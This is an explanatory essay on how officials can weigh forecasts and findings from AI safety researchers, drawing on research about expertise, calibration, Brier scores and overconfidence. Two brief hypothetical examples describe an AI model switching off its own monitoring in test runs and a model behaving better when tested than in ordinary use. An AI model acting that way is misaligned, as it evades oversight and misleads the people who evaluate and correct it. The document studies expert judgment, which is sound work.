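# How policymakers should weigh advice from a young field with few senior experts

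## What it means to weigh advice from a young field

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Its subjects range from measurable faults in today's models to the possibility that future systems escape human control. Governments have begun to ask its researchers for advice, often about events that have never happened. The field is young, meaning that few of its members have long careers in it and few of its predictions can be checked yet.

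Suppose an official has to decide whether the developers of the most capable AI models should need a licence. The official asks three AI safety researchers for the chance that an AI system causes a disaster with more than a thousand deaths before 2035, and they answer 2%, 15% and 50%. Each can defend the number at length, and each has worked on the subject for between three and six years. Reading their papers won't settle the matter, because the official lacks the training to judge them. In cardiology or bridge engineering, the official could rely on seniority and ask someone who has run a department for twenty years, but AI safety has hardly anyone with that much experience.

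### How large and how old the field is

According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people worked full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand did by 2025. Hilton (2023) estimated in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* that there were around 400 at the start of 2023. If these counts are comparable, at least 60% of the people working in the field in 2025 had joined within the previous three years.

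Estimates of the field's size may not be comparable. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) wrote that everybody focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, gives a figure of roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That leaves out universities, non-profits and governments. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 people who took courses from one training organisation, BlueDot Impact, now hold full-time AI safety roles. Either the field has grown a good deal since 2025 or people are counting different things as AI safety work.

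The evidence on length of experience is better. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and the neighbouring field of AI ethics. They recruited mainly through a conference that both groups attend. Mean experience was 4.44 years, counting anyone above ten years as ten. Sixty-three respondents had five years or fewer, including 31 with two or fewer, and only six had ten or more. Time spent on safety itself may be shorter, because the question asked about research on "AI or AI-related topics". The sample included 27 students, which could pull the average down. But Bo and colleagues also date the formal beginnings of both fields to the mid-2010s, so even a perfectly representative sample would include few people with long careers in them.

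Many of these people are senior in another field. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, reports that its respondents had most often spent five to ten years in their main area of expertise, usually machine learning or computer science. A researcher may therefore have long experience in the parent field but be new to the official's question. Average experience in the young field is unlikely to rise soon, because about 2,000 people will pass through AI safety research fellowships in 2026, according to an estimate from two training organisations cited by 80,000 Hours.

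### Five kinds of evidence open to a layperson

The official's problem has a standard treatment in philosophy. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can reasonably trust one expert over a rival without becoming an expert too. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

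**Arguments.** Most premises in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a layperson cannot tell whether they are true. The layperson can still watch how experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other does not, that is some sign that the first knows more, though Goldman warns that a practised debater can give the same impression through polish and speed. A young field has fewer settled results to support its arguments, so an unanswered objection may only mean that nobody has run the experiment yet.

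**Agreement.** Counting heads looks like the obvious next step, and Goldman shows with a little probability theory why it can mislead. Let H be a disputed claim. Learning that expert X believes H should multiply the layperson's odds on H by

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false).

Learning that Y believes it too should multiply the odds again, by

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

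Suppose the official initially gives H a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4, and each expert is twice as likely to believe H if it is true as if it is false. X's opinion doubles the odds to 2 to 4, or 33%. If Y reached the same view independently, the odds double again to 4 to 4, or 50%. If Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right, the likelihood ratio for Y's opinion is 1 and the official should stay at 33%, however sincere and well qualified Y is.

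Small fields are prone to shared mistakes, since people who learned from the same few courses may have picked up the same errors. 80,000 Hours describes a survey of several hundred people in AI safety by Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. Over 60% of them named a specific recruitment or training project among the most important influences on their choice of path. Still, *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an account of 17 interviews with experts in the field, reports more opposition to the field's standard views than the interviewer had expected, including to the view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. This disagreement suggests some independent thinking, but it also leaves officials without a consensus to rely on.

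**Appraisals and credentials.** Goldman treats a degree or a post as another form of agreement, because established authorities use it to certify that a candidate has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. A young field has few established authorities, and its members bring credentials from other fields. Of the 93 researchers Bo and colleagues surveyed, 41 had completed a doctorate, but a doctorate in machine learning certifies skill at building and testing models and is little evidence of skill at judging the odds of a catastrophe. The field's branches also disagree about which methods produce valid evidence. Technical researchers in the survey valued studies with human participants less than social scientists did, so a researcher's appraisal of a colleague may depend on the researcher's own branch.

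**Interests and biases.** A layperson can often find evidence of these. Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An official can just as easily find out who employs an AI safety researcher. Someone who works at an AI company has a stake in its products, and someone at a safety non-profit depends on donors who already consider the risk large. Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole discipline, such as overstating results to attract funds, because agreement among colleagues then hides it. AI safety is exposed to one such bias because people who think the danger is negligible seldom make a career of studying it.

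Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a layperson can get. In his example, only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on the day can check. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, and a layperson can see this without learning astronomy. Laypeople can then also trust the people whom proven experts train and vouch for. A young field offers less of both kinds of evidence, because few of its forecasts have reached their date and it has few proven senior experts to train and vouch for others.

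Older fields have had more time to build track records, but often don't use them. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, observe that high-level panels commonly ask the public to trust their members' credentials rather than their records of accurate prediction. Expert elicitation is the formal collection of experts' judgments as probabilities or ranges where data are lacking. Colson and Cooke's method makes up for a missing record by asking experts seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts do not.

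Some philosophers doubt that laypeople can weigh expert advice successfully. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up the problem as Goldman framed it, while granting that laypeople do even worse when they try to settle an expert dispute on its merits. An official considering a licensing bill can't suspend judgment as a philosopher can, because leaving the law as it stands is also a decision.

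### Probabilities, ranges and scores

To build or read a track record, the official needs to know what a researcher's probabilities mean. When a researcher gives a 15% chance that someone will steal the code and parameters of a leading AI model next year, the 15% is a degree of belief. It can't be a frequency, because next year happens only once. A 15% degree of belief means that the researcher would be equally content with a prize that pays if the theft occurs and the same prize for drawing a red ball from an urn with 15 red balls and 85 white ones.

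For quantities, analysts usually ask experts for three numbers, the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. An expert asked how many months it will take for a freely downloadable model to match today's best commercial one might answer 2, 6 and 20. This means the expert sees a 5% chance that the true figure is below 2, an even chance that it is below 6, and a 5% chance that it is above 20. The span from 2 to 20 is the expert's 90% range. It need not be symmetrical, and this one extends further above 6 than below it. Hilton gave the 2023 headcount similarly, as a best guess with a 90% interval.

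An expert is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches their results, so about 90% of the ranges they give with 90% confidence should contain the truth. Over ten questions, such an expert should expect one miss. Colson and Cooke calculate that bad luck would cause three or more misses with a probability of 7%, and five or more with a probability of 0.2%. Ten questions can therefore expose gross overconfidence, but they are a weak test for mild overconfidence.

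Good calibration does not require much knowledge. If it rains on 12 days out of 40, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated and has told nobody anything about tomorrow. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, captures both qualities in one number. For each yes-or-no question, take the probability the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result; then average over all the questions:

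Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The table compares three forecasters over the same 40 days.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% every day | Yes | 0.21 |
| B | 90% on ten days, nine of them wet; 10% on thirty days, three of them wet | Yes | 0.09 |
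| C | 100% and 0% on the same days as B | No | 0.10 |

A and B are equally well calibrated, but B knows far more. C has the same information as B but overstates it, claiming certainty and being wrong on four days. This worsens C's Brier score by only a hundredth of a point. Because a respectable Brier score can hide overconfidence, calibration has to be checked separately.

### Findings, forecasts and recommendations

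None of these tools applies to everything an adviser says. Suppose an adviser writes in a memo that a model switched off its own monitoring in 14 of 200 test runs, that loss of control over such systems is therefore likely within ten years, and that the government should license large training runs. The first claim is a finding, the second a forecast, and the third a recommendation, and the official has different grounds for accepting each.

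A finding is a record of what somebody observed. Another laboratory can check it by repeating the 200 runs, and the author's age doesn't affect whether the count is right. Experience matters mostly in designing the test, for instance in noticing that the instructions had nudged the model towards the switch.

The forecast of loss of control within ten years goes beyond the data, and nobody can check it until its date arrives. The forecasters' calibration and track record are directly relevant to judging it. The outcome may also be something nobody can predict well, because it depends partly on what companies and governments do in the meantime. Colson and Cooke cite a warning in the literature that predictive expertise may not exist at all where an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour.

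A recommendation adds a judgment about costs and whose interests count. Two researchers can agree on a 5% risk and still disagree about licensing, because one expects licences to protect large firms from competition and is more concerned about that. Colson and Cooke use their method only for quantities, not preferences. An official has reason to make the same distinction, because expertise about AI systems gives no special authority on how much a country should pay to reduce a risk. An official can consistently accept the memo's finding, discount its forecast and reject its advice.

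### The argument from seniority

The case for discounting a young field's advice is simple enough to set out in three lines.

1. Seniority signals accuracy: people with long careers in a subject judge it better, on average, than people with short ones.
2. AI safety has few senior people.
3. So advice from AI safety researchers deserves less weight.

The survey by Bo and colleagues supports the second line. The first is an empirical claim that may hold for findings, where practice improves test design, but fail for forecasts. The conclusion also needs a comparison. The field's advice deserves less weight than a cardiologist's advice on hearts, but the official isn't choosing between those two. The realistic alternatives are a senior computer scientist who has never studied the risk, a company with a product to sell, or the official's own hunch. The argument has force only if one of these is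 a better guide to the risk.

Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts are open to much the same biases. If that holds generally, the first line is false, and a long career is no reason to trust an expert more, even in an old field.

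## Does seniority predict good judgment?

The evidence Mizrahi cites compares experts with novices. The argument from seniority depends on a narrower comparison, between people with long careers in a subject and people who know the subject but came to it recently. To make this comparison, a researcher has to record each person's standing, ask questions whose answers they can't look up, and check their answers against the truth. Researchers have run roughly this kind of test on life scientists, economists and political analysts.

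### Life scientists answering factual questions

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested 123 specialists from fields including epidemiology, veterinary science and ecology at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. The groups of 13 to 25 mixed relative novices with people who had decades of experience. Participants introduced themselves briefly, in some workshops for about a minute each, then privately rated themselves and everyone else from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each person to do on test questions about the workshop's subject.

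Participants in each workshop answered five to ten factual questions, giving a best guess and a range for each. The organisers took the correct answers from sources such as unpublished results and regulators' databases. In most workshops, participants saw and discussed one another's answers, then answered again in private.

Participants expected seniority to matter. Across the workshops, the correlation between a person's years of experience and their average rating from colleagues ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Participants' ratings of themselves also correlated with their colleagues' ratings of them, at 0.68 to 0.94, even in groups where most participants were strangers.

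These ratings hardly predicted accuracy. Burgman and colleagues scored each person by the average distance between their best guesses and the true answers, rescaled so that every question counted about equally. Lower scores are better, so a negative correlation between rating and score means higher-rated experts came closer to the truth.

| Workshop | People | Questions | Correlation before discussion | Correlation after discussion |
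|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 10 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Biosecurity | 24 | 10 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Frog ecology | 13 | 8 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health and medicine | 25 | 5 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | 6 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 8 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

None of the twelve correlations is statistically significant. Every group contained at least one person who was consistently accurate compared with the rest, and Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to find such people is to test them.

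That conclusion may understate the value of seniority. In a group of 20, a correlation must exceed about 0.444 in size to be statistically significant, and the risk analysts' −0.441 just missed. After discussion, higher-rated experts did better in five of the six correlations, although one of the five is practically zero. The average of the six, with larger groups weighted more heavily, is about −0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.36 to 0.01. If that figure is right and the scores are roughly bell-shaped, an official who always trusted the higher-rated of two experts would pick the more accurate one about 56% of the time. The real advantage could be somewhat larger, because luck affects anyone's score on five to ten questions and hides part of any relationship. Years of experience affect these correlations only through the peer ratings, which also reflect whatever else impressed colleagues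 in a short introduction.

Among the frog ecologists, the correlation moved from 0.19 before discussion to −0.47 after it, because several of the most experienced people improved their answers substantially once they had clarified the questions and heard other opinions. Perhaps long experience helps people use what colleagues tell them, but one workshop of 13 people is too small to establish that.

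### Economists forecasting experiments

Officials usually want to know what will happen if the government does something. DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, tested academics on a question of that kind. Nearly 10,000 online workers pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair of presses. Each worker saw one of 18 versions of the instructions, which tried to motivate people in different ways, such as payment per 100 points, a donation to charity, or a comparison with other workers. The researchers gave 208 economists and psychologists the average score for three versions and asked them to forecast the other 15.

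Full professors forecast no better than assistant professors, and the most-cited third of the academics did no better than the least-cited third. The raw figures lean in favor of the junior and less-cited academics, but when DellaVigna and Pope analyzed rank, citations and field together, none had a significant effect. Having published on the topic of a particular version didn't help either. A group of 147 doctoral students did at least as well as the academics. Senior people don't appear to have finished the survey faster or taken less care, so rushing probably doesn't explain these results. The academics had predicted that the 15 most-cited among them would be more accurate than the rest.

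Accuracy on a single forecast was a better guide. One version paid 4 cents per 100 points, and forecasters could estimate its effect from the results they already had for 1 cent and 10 cents. Academics who came 100 points closer to the truth on this version were, on average, about 9 points closer on the others. That is a small difference compared with the average error of 169 points, but nothing else DellaVigna and Pope measured consistently predicted the academics' accuracy. The link was two to three times as strong among students and online workers who made the same forecasts. By combining accuracy on this forecast with measures of effort and confidence, the researchers could identify a group, made up of a fifth of the students, that beat the typical academic by about 15%.

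Asking several people helped much more than asking an eminent one. The average of all 208 forecasts had an error of 93 points and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasters. Averaging the forecasts of five academics cut the typical error from 169 points to 114.

Training did make some difference. Undergraduates, business students and online workers were worse than the academics at forecasting the size of the effects, though they ranked the versions from least to most effective just as well. Pressing keys for small sums is very different from public policy. The academics also had little practice, since economists seldom record their forecasts of experimental results and so seldom learn how accurate those forecasts are.

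### Political analysts looking years ahead

Political analysts forecast more often, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock followed 284 of them for almost 20 years, publishing the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), a paper he co-wrote, reports that these experts made about 29,000 predictions on subjects such as economic growth and the risk of war. They typically divided their confidence among three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election.

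According to an online summary of *Expert Political Judgment*, the experts averaged 12 years of experience, and their forecasts were barely more accurate than assigning each of three outcomes an equal chance. Neither additional years in the field nor forecasting within their own specialty made a difference to their accuracy.

Thinking style mattered more than seniority. Tetlock called experts "hedgehogs" if they applied one big idea to everything and "foxes" if they drew on many small, sometimes conflicting ideas. Foxes forecast better, and when events surprised them, they moved their beliefs about 59% as far as probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. An official can look for this trait by asking advisers what they have changed their minds about and why.

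Tetlock does not think his results justify ignoring experts, who outperformed a comparison group of Berkeley undergraduates. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, he called using his book to dismiss expert opinion on Brexit "a somewhat dangerous misreading".

Little evidence supports the premise that long careers bring better judgment in forecasting. There is no case for favouring the young specialist either, because neither the economists nor the political analysts forecast better on their own topics than on others. If the official must choose between an AI safety researcher with four years' experience and an eminent computer scientist who has never studied the risk, these results give no reason to trust either one's long-range forecast over the other's.

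### When experience produces skill

Experience clearly improves some judgments. In one neonatal intensive care unit, nurses could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, use this case to ask when a professional's intuition deserves trust. They came to the question from opposite sides. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, and Gary Klein had studied the skill of people such as fire commanders. They agreed on two conditions:

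1. The environment contains cues that reliably go with what happens next.
2. The person has had enough practice to learn those cues, with feedback that is quick and clear.

The nurses met both conditions, since their work had regular patterns and they had the chance to learn them. In Kahneman and Klein's view, Tetlock's political experts did not meet even the first, because large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast far ahead. If that is right, another twenty years in the job would not have improved their forecasts.

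Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he gave them the disease and each new case seemed to confirm his intuition.

Shanteau's *Competence in experts* (1992) argued that researchers disagreed about experts largely because they had studied different kinds of task. His review found skill among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor, for example, may be good at checking unpaid invoices but bad at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm in most professions. They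 add that professionals have trouble seeing where their own skill stops, so an official can learn little from an adviser's confidence.

*The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) reports that weather forecasters, who learn within a day or so whether they were right, made highly accurate temperature and rain forecasts. Differences between the two tasks were much larger than differences between forecasters. An official should therefore ask what kind of judgment an adviser is making before asking how long the adviser has been making it.

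### Running evaluations and forecasting catastrophe

AI safety researchers do both kinds of work. Many run evaluations, in which they give a model a set of tasks and record what it does. The same people may also forecast catastrophes. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) lists task traits that favour expert skill, based on Shanteau and on Kahneman and Klein. The table applies the most relevant traits to running evaluations and forecasting catastrophes.

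| Trait that favours skill | Running evaluations | Forecasting an AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Available feedback | Within hours or days | None until the date arrives |
| Repetition | Hundreds of similar runs | A unique event |
| Objective analysis | Mostly, from records of the model's actions | Very little |
| A problem that splits into parts | Yes, task by task | Yes, but most parts are also uncertain |
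| A subject that stays the same | No, because new models keep arriving | No |
| Judgments about things, not human behaviour | Mostly | No, because companies and governments affect the outcome |

Evaluations have most of the traits that should let people improve with practice. A researcher who suspects that a confusingly worded task is inflating a model's failure rate can reword the task, run it again and have the result that evening. A few years of practice may be enough. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate of 10,000 hours for a chess master and say most skills take less. A full-time researcher working 1,800 hours a year would reach 10,000 in under six years, so a shortage of people with twenty years' experience is less of a handicap here. Some of what a veteran learned on older models may also no longer apply.

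*The Moderating Effects of Problem Characteristics* provides some evidence that experience helps in designing tests. On a complex, moderately structured problem, experts selected fewer but more informative pieces of evidence than novices did and made more accurate judgments. Choosing what to test in a new model looks like this type of problem.

Experience can still mislead people who evaluate AI models. If a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, each test that finds no problem will increase evaluators' confidence in a method that doesn't work. More years of such results would add to their confidence without improving their accuracy.

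Forecasting a catastrophe has almost none of the traits that help experts judge well. Armstrong and Sotala examined predictions of when AI would match human abilities and found only one trait clearly in the forecasters' favour, which was that people expect and allow some errors. Forecasting a catastrophe is at least as hard, since it also depends on human behaviour. Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, so a researcher may object that their conclusions don't apply to a forecast from an explicit model. But somebody has to choose the model's factors, and Armstrong and Sotala point out that this too takes expert judgment. Breaking the problem into parts should still help, especially where some parts can be tested sooner.

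Officials should disregard Armstrong and Sotala's further claim that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded how each prediction was justified, not who made it. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. The argument from missing feedback doesn't depend on that result.

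An official is most likely to go wrong when the same researcher provides both evaluations and forecasts of disaster. If the researcher's evaluations have held up for years, the official will naturally tend to trust the forecasts too, though only the evaluations have earned that trust. The researcher may also trust their own forecasts too much. Kahneman and Klein describe professionals who get plenty of feedback on short-term tasks, but little on long-term ones, as especially prone to overconfidence about the long term.

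The difficulty remains when policymakers call in senior people from an older field, such as national security. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) points out that important events in national security are rare, that practitioners seldom state how uncertain they are, and that the most important judgments are often classified. Thirty years of experience therefore gives a general or an intelligence chief little practice in forecasting. Forecasts a few months ahead, such as whether a model will reach a given test score by June, are more promising because a researcher who writes them down can collect dozens of results in a few years.

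### What senior people offer besides accuracy

Even if seniority does little to make forecasts more accurate, an official may still want senior advisers, partly because they remember failures. Kahneman and Klein recommend a premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster and each member spends two minutes writing down why. Someone who has watched an inspection scheme turn into mere paperwork should have more to write than someone who has only read about it.

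Senior people also tend to know how institutions work. Whether a licensing agency could hire enough inspectors, or how long a contested rule would spend in court, may matter as much to the bill as the probability of disaster. A researcher with four years in a laboratory has had little chance to learn these things.

Seniority is an uncertain guide to independence. A tenured professor can contradict an AI company at little personal risk, while a junior researcher may hope to work for one of a handful of employers. But the most senior person available may be a company's founder, who has more money at stake than anyone else, so the official still has to check for conflicts of interest.

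People from outside AI safety can supply memory of past failures and knowledge of institutions. A retired drug regulator has both, and could sit on the same panel as a 28-year-old who runs evaluations. An official could ask the regulator how licensing schemes go wrong and the evaluator what the tests measured.

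## How overconfident experts are

Officials will ask the members of any expert panel how sure they are, and the answers will shape the policy. For example, officials can use a 90% range for when a dangerous capability will become widely available to decide when a rule takes effect. If experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow, officials will prepare for too few outcomes.

### Three meanings of overconfidence

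Psychologists have used "overconfidence" for three different faults. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separate them with the example of a ten-question quiz. Overestimation is thinking you got five right when you got three. Overplacement is thinking you came top when half the class beat you. Overprecision is being too certain of a belief, whether or not it is flattering. If 100 students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five, and 20 of them scored above five, the group is overprecise.

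Someone can have one of these faults without the others. Moore and Healy gave people 18 quizzes and, after each one, asked them to estimate their own score and another participant's. On hard quizzes, people overestimated their own scores by about 0.8 points but underrated themselves relative to the other person. On easy quizzes, they underestimated their own scores but overrated themselves relative to the other person. Overprecision, or being too sure of one's estimates, appeared at every level of difficulty and in every round, even though participants saw their full results after each quiz. They were about 90% confident in ranges that contained the true score 73% of the time.

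An official has little reason to care whether an adviser overrates their own rank, since rank is a poor guide to accuracy. Overestimation matters when the adviser promises to deliver something, such as a working test by June. Overprecision directly affects the policy. Suppose an adviser's 90% range for when a freely downloadable model will match today's best commercial one is four to eight months, but the evidence only justifies two to twenty. The official schedules new safeguards for month four. If the model arrives in month two, which the adviser's range left out, the government is unprepared.

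The width of a range can be informative even when its stated confidence is wrong. In the quiz experiment, people who gave wider ranges for their own scores tended to be further from the truth, with a correlation of 0.54. An official who doubts that an adviser's 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time can still learn something from which questions get wider ranges.

### Ecologists and their students

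McBride, Fidler and Burgman (2012), in *Evaluating the accuracy and calibration of expert predictions under uncertainty*, asked experts in four branches of ecology to predict the results of studies that journals had accepted but not yet published. The experts read each article's introduction and methods, then gave a range for each result and their confidence in that range. Their 80% ranges contained the actual result only 49% to 65% of the time. Students made the same predictions for one of the four branches, and their 80% ranges contained the result 76% of the time, close to the 80% that perfect calibration would produce.

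The experts' best guesses were still closer to the truth on average than the students', though the best students beat the worst experts. Years of experience, publications and self-rated expertise were not consistently related to performance.

These results are consistent because a range can contain the true value either by being centered near it or by being wide. Suppose 60% of the seedlings in an experiment survive. An expert guesses 50%, with a range of 45% to 55%, and a student guesses 40%, with a range of 20% to 70%. The expert's guess is twice as close, but only the student's range contains the answer. An official who needs a single number should ask the expert, but one who needs to know what to prepare for may get a more realistic range from the student.

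A junior panel may therefore know less than a senior one but report its uncertainty more accurately. This conflicts with young people's reputation for overconfidence, but *Overconfidence over the lifespan* points out that the reputation comes mostly from their overestimating their chances of success, and less from their being too sure they are right. The evidence that juniors are better calibrated is thin, however, because it comes from one group of students in one branch of ecology.

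The official may be able to get both knowledge and calibration if an analyst keeps the expert's best guess and widens the range around it. If errors follow a bell curve, the ecologists' ranges would have needed to be about 1.4 to 1.9 times as wide to contain the truth 80% of the time. *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence* (Clemen and Lichtendahl, 2002) proposes a statistical model for making this kind of correction. But a young field has few past forecasts from which to estimate how much to widen the ranges.

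### Whether older sciences do better

Ecology is hard to forecast, so physics might be a fairer test of whether experts in mature fields are less overconfident. Physicists have published error estimates for generations. A physicist who reports a constant as 100 ± 1, where 1 is the standard deviation, implies a 98% chance that the true value is within 2.33 of 100. Later, more precise measurements show how often such claims were right.

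*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) examined how often scientists' errors were larger than their stated uncertainty allowed. According to the blog Overcoming Bias, this happened with 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties, when the scientists' 98% ranges implied only 2%. In seven other sets, of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share ran from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. CCSP (2008), a draft report from the US Climate Change Science Program, gives a range of 5% to 50% for people in psychological experiments. The particle physicists were near the low end of that range, but some of the other scientists did no better than the worst experimental subjects.

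Henrion and Fischhoff examined measurements of physical constants, including the speed of light. Between 1935 and 1941, measurements of the speed of light converged on a value 17 kilometres per second below the one physicists accept today. The agreement between laboratories was misleading, possibly because experimenters looked harder for mistakes when their results differed from the value accepted at the time than when they matched it.

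Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, noted that physicists often based a stated error on repeated observations under carefully controlled conditions. Repetition reveals only random scatter, so an error calculated this way leaves out any fault that all the observations share, such as a badly calibrated instrument. The same applies to tests of AI models. For the model that switched off its monitoring in 14 of 200 runs, ordinary statistics give a 95% interval of about 4% to 11% for the underlying rate. That interval accounts for chance variation but not for the possibility that an oddly worded instruction affected all 200 runs. Even an adviser's findings can therefore come with error bars that are too narrow.

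An old field has a record of its own mistakes. After many apparent discoveries failed to hold up, particle physicists began to require, before claiming a discovery, a result so extreme that chance alone would produce it less than once in three million tries. AI safety researchers have too short a record to know how strict their own rule should be.

Epidemiology is another established science, but in 2020 epidemiologists had to forecast the course of a new disease. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports an April 2020 survey of 140 British experts, mostly statisticians, disease modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists, and 2,086 members of the public. Each person answered four questions about where the pandemic would stand at the end of the year, giving a best guess and a range they were 75% confident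 would contain the outcome. The last three columns of the table show how often the ranges did contain it. "Numerate" laypeople are those who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

| Question | Outcome | Experts' median guess | Experts | Numerate laypeople | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 36% | 16% | 10% |
| UK infections | about 6.4 million | 4 million | 40% | 12% | 8% |
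| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 42% | 10% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 57% | 27% | 20% |

A well-calibrated person would expect to catch three of the four outcomes. On average, the experts caught 1.8 and the public caught 0.5. Age made no detectable difference.

The survey probably exaggerates the experts' overconfidence somewhat. They were volunteers from social media who answered without preparation, and they gave their best guesses first, which tends to narrow the ranges people give. The questions were also related, so one surprise about the size of the epidemic could make several answers wrong. But specialists made similar mistakes. Recchia and colleagues describe a survey from mid-March 2020 in which 18 American experts in modelling infectious diseases forecast the number of reported US cases by 29 March. Their combined 80% range was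 10,500 to 81,500, and the actual number was 139,061. The top of that range was almost eight times the bottom, so even a range that looks very cautious can be too narrow. The same group's range for US deaths over the whole year, 195,000 to 1.2 million, did contain the actual total of 379,705.

Overconfidence also appears outside epidemics. Recchia and colleagues cite an analysis by Lin and Bier of 27 studies, in which professionals gave about 5,000 ranges, with 90% confidence, on questions in their own fields. In every study, fewer than 90% of the ranges contained the true answer.

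Members of the public were much worse calibrated than experts on COVID-19, while students were better calibrated than experts on ecology. This is probably because the students knew enough about ecology to see how an experiment might turn out differently, whereas many laypeople in April 2020 had no idea how far a new virus could spread. If so, the ecology result supports listening to junior specialists, but not replacing specialists with confident outsiders.

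### What reduces overconfidence

Changing the question helps. Analysts commonly fix the confidence level and ask the expert for a range to match. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested a format in which experts choose the range and then rate it:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest the figure could be?
2. Realistically, what is the highest it could be?
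3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the range you gave contains the true figure?

Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* that asking for the extremes first makes experts consider the evidence for them before a best guess can anchor their thinking. They usually restrict the fourth answer, the expert's confidence that the range contains the truth, to between 50% and 100%, because an expert who is less than 50% confident thinks the truth probably lies outside the range.

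Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tried the four-step format on groups of 21, 24 and 34 specialists in public health and ecology. When converted to a common 80% confidence level, the experts' ranges contained the true value 68% of the time. This gap of 12 percentage points (95% interval 3.5 to 20) was a substantial improvement on earlier studies. In two of the three studies, the four-step format appeared to work better than asking for a range at a fixed confidence level. The estimated improvement was moderate, at 0.61 standard deviations, but its 95% interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be close to zero.

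Because experts choose their own confidence levels, an analyst has to convert the ranges before comparing them. Hemming and colleagues stretch each side of the range in proportion:

new lowest = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × (target confidence / stated confidence)

new highest = best guess + (highest − best guess) × (target confidence / stated confidence)

Suppose an expert's best guess is that a freely downloadable model will match today's best commercial one in 6 months, and the expert is 60% confident that it will take between 3 and 12 months. An analyst can turn this into an 80% range by multiplying the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 80/60, or about 1.33. The distance to the lower end grows from 3 months to 4, and the distance to the upper end grows from 6 to 8, so the new range is 2 to 14 months.

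This rule is an approximation. If each side of the expert's uncertainty followed a bell curve, the multiplier would be 1.52 and the range would be about 1.4 to 15 months. Hemming and colleagues use the simpler rule mainly so that experts can compare answers during a discussion, and experts who disagree with their converted range can change it afterwards. The conversion does not correct overconfidence, because it only restates the expert's belief at a different confidence level. If the 60% range was too narrow, the 80% range probably is too.

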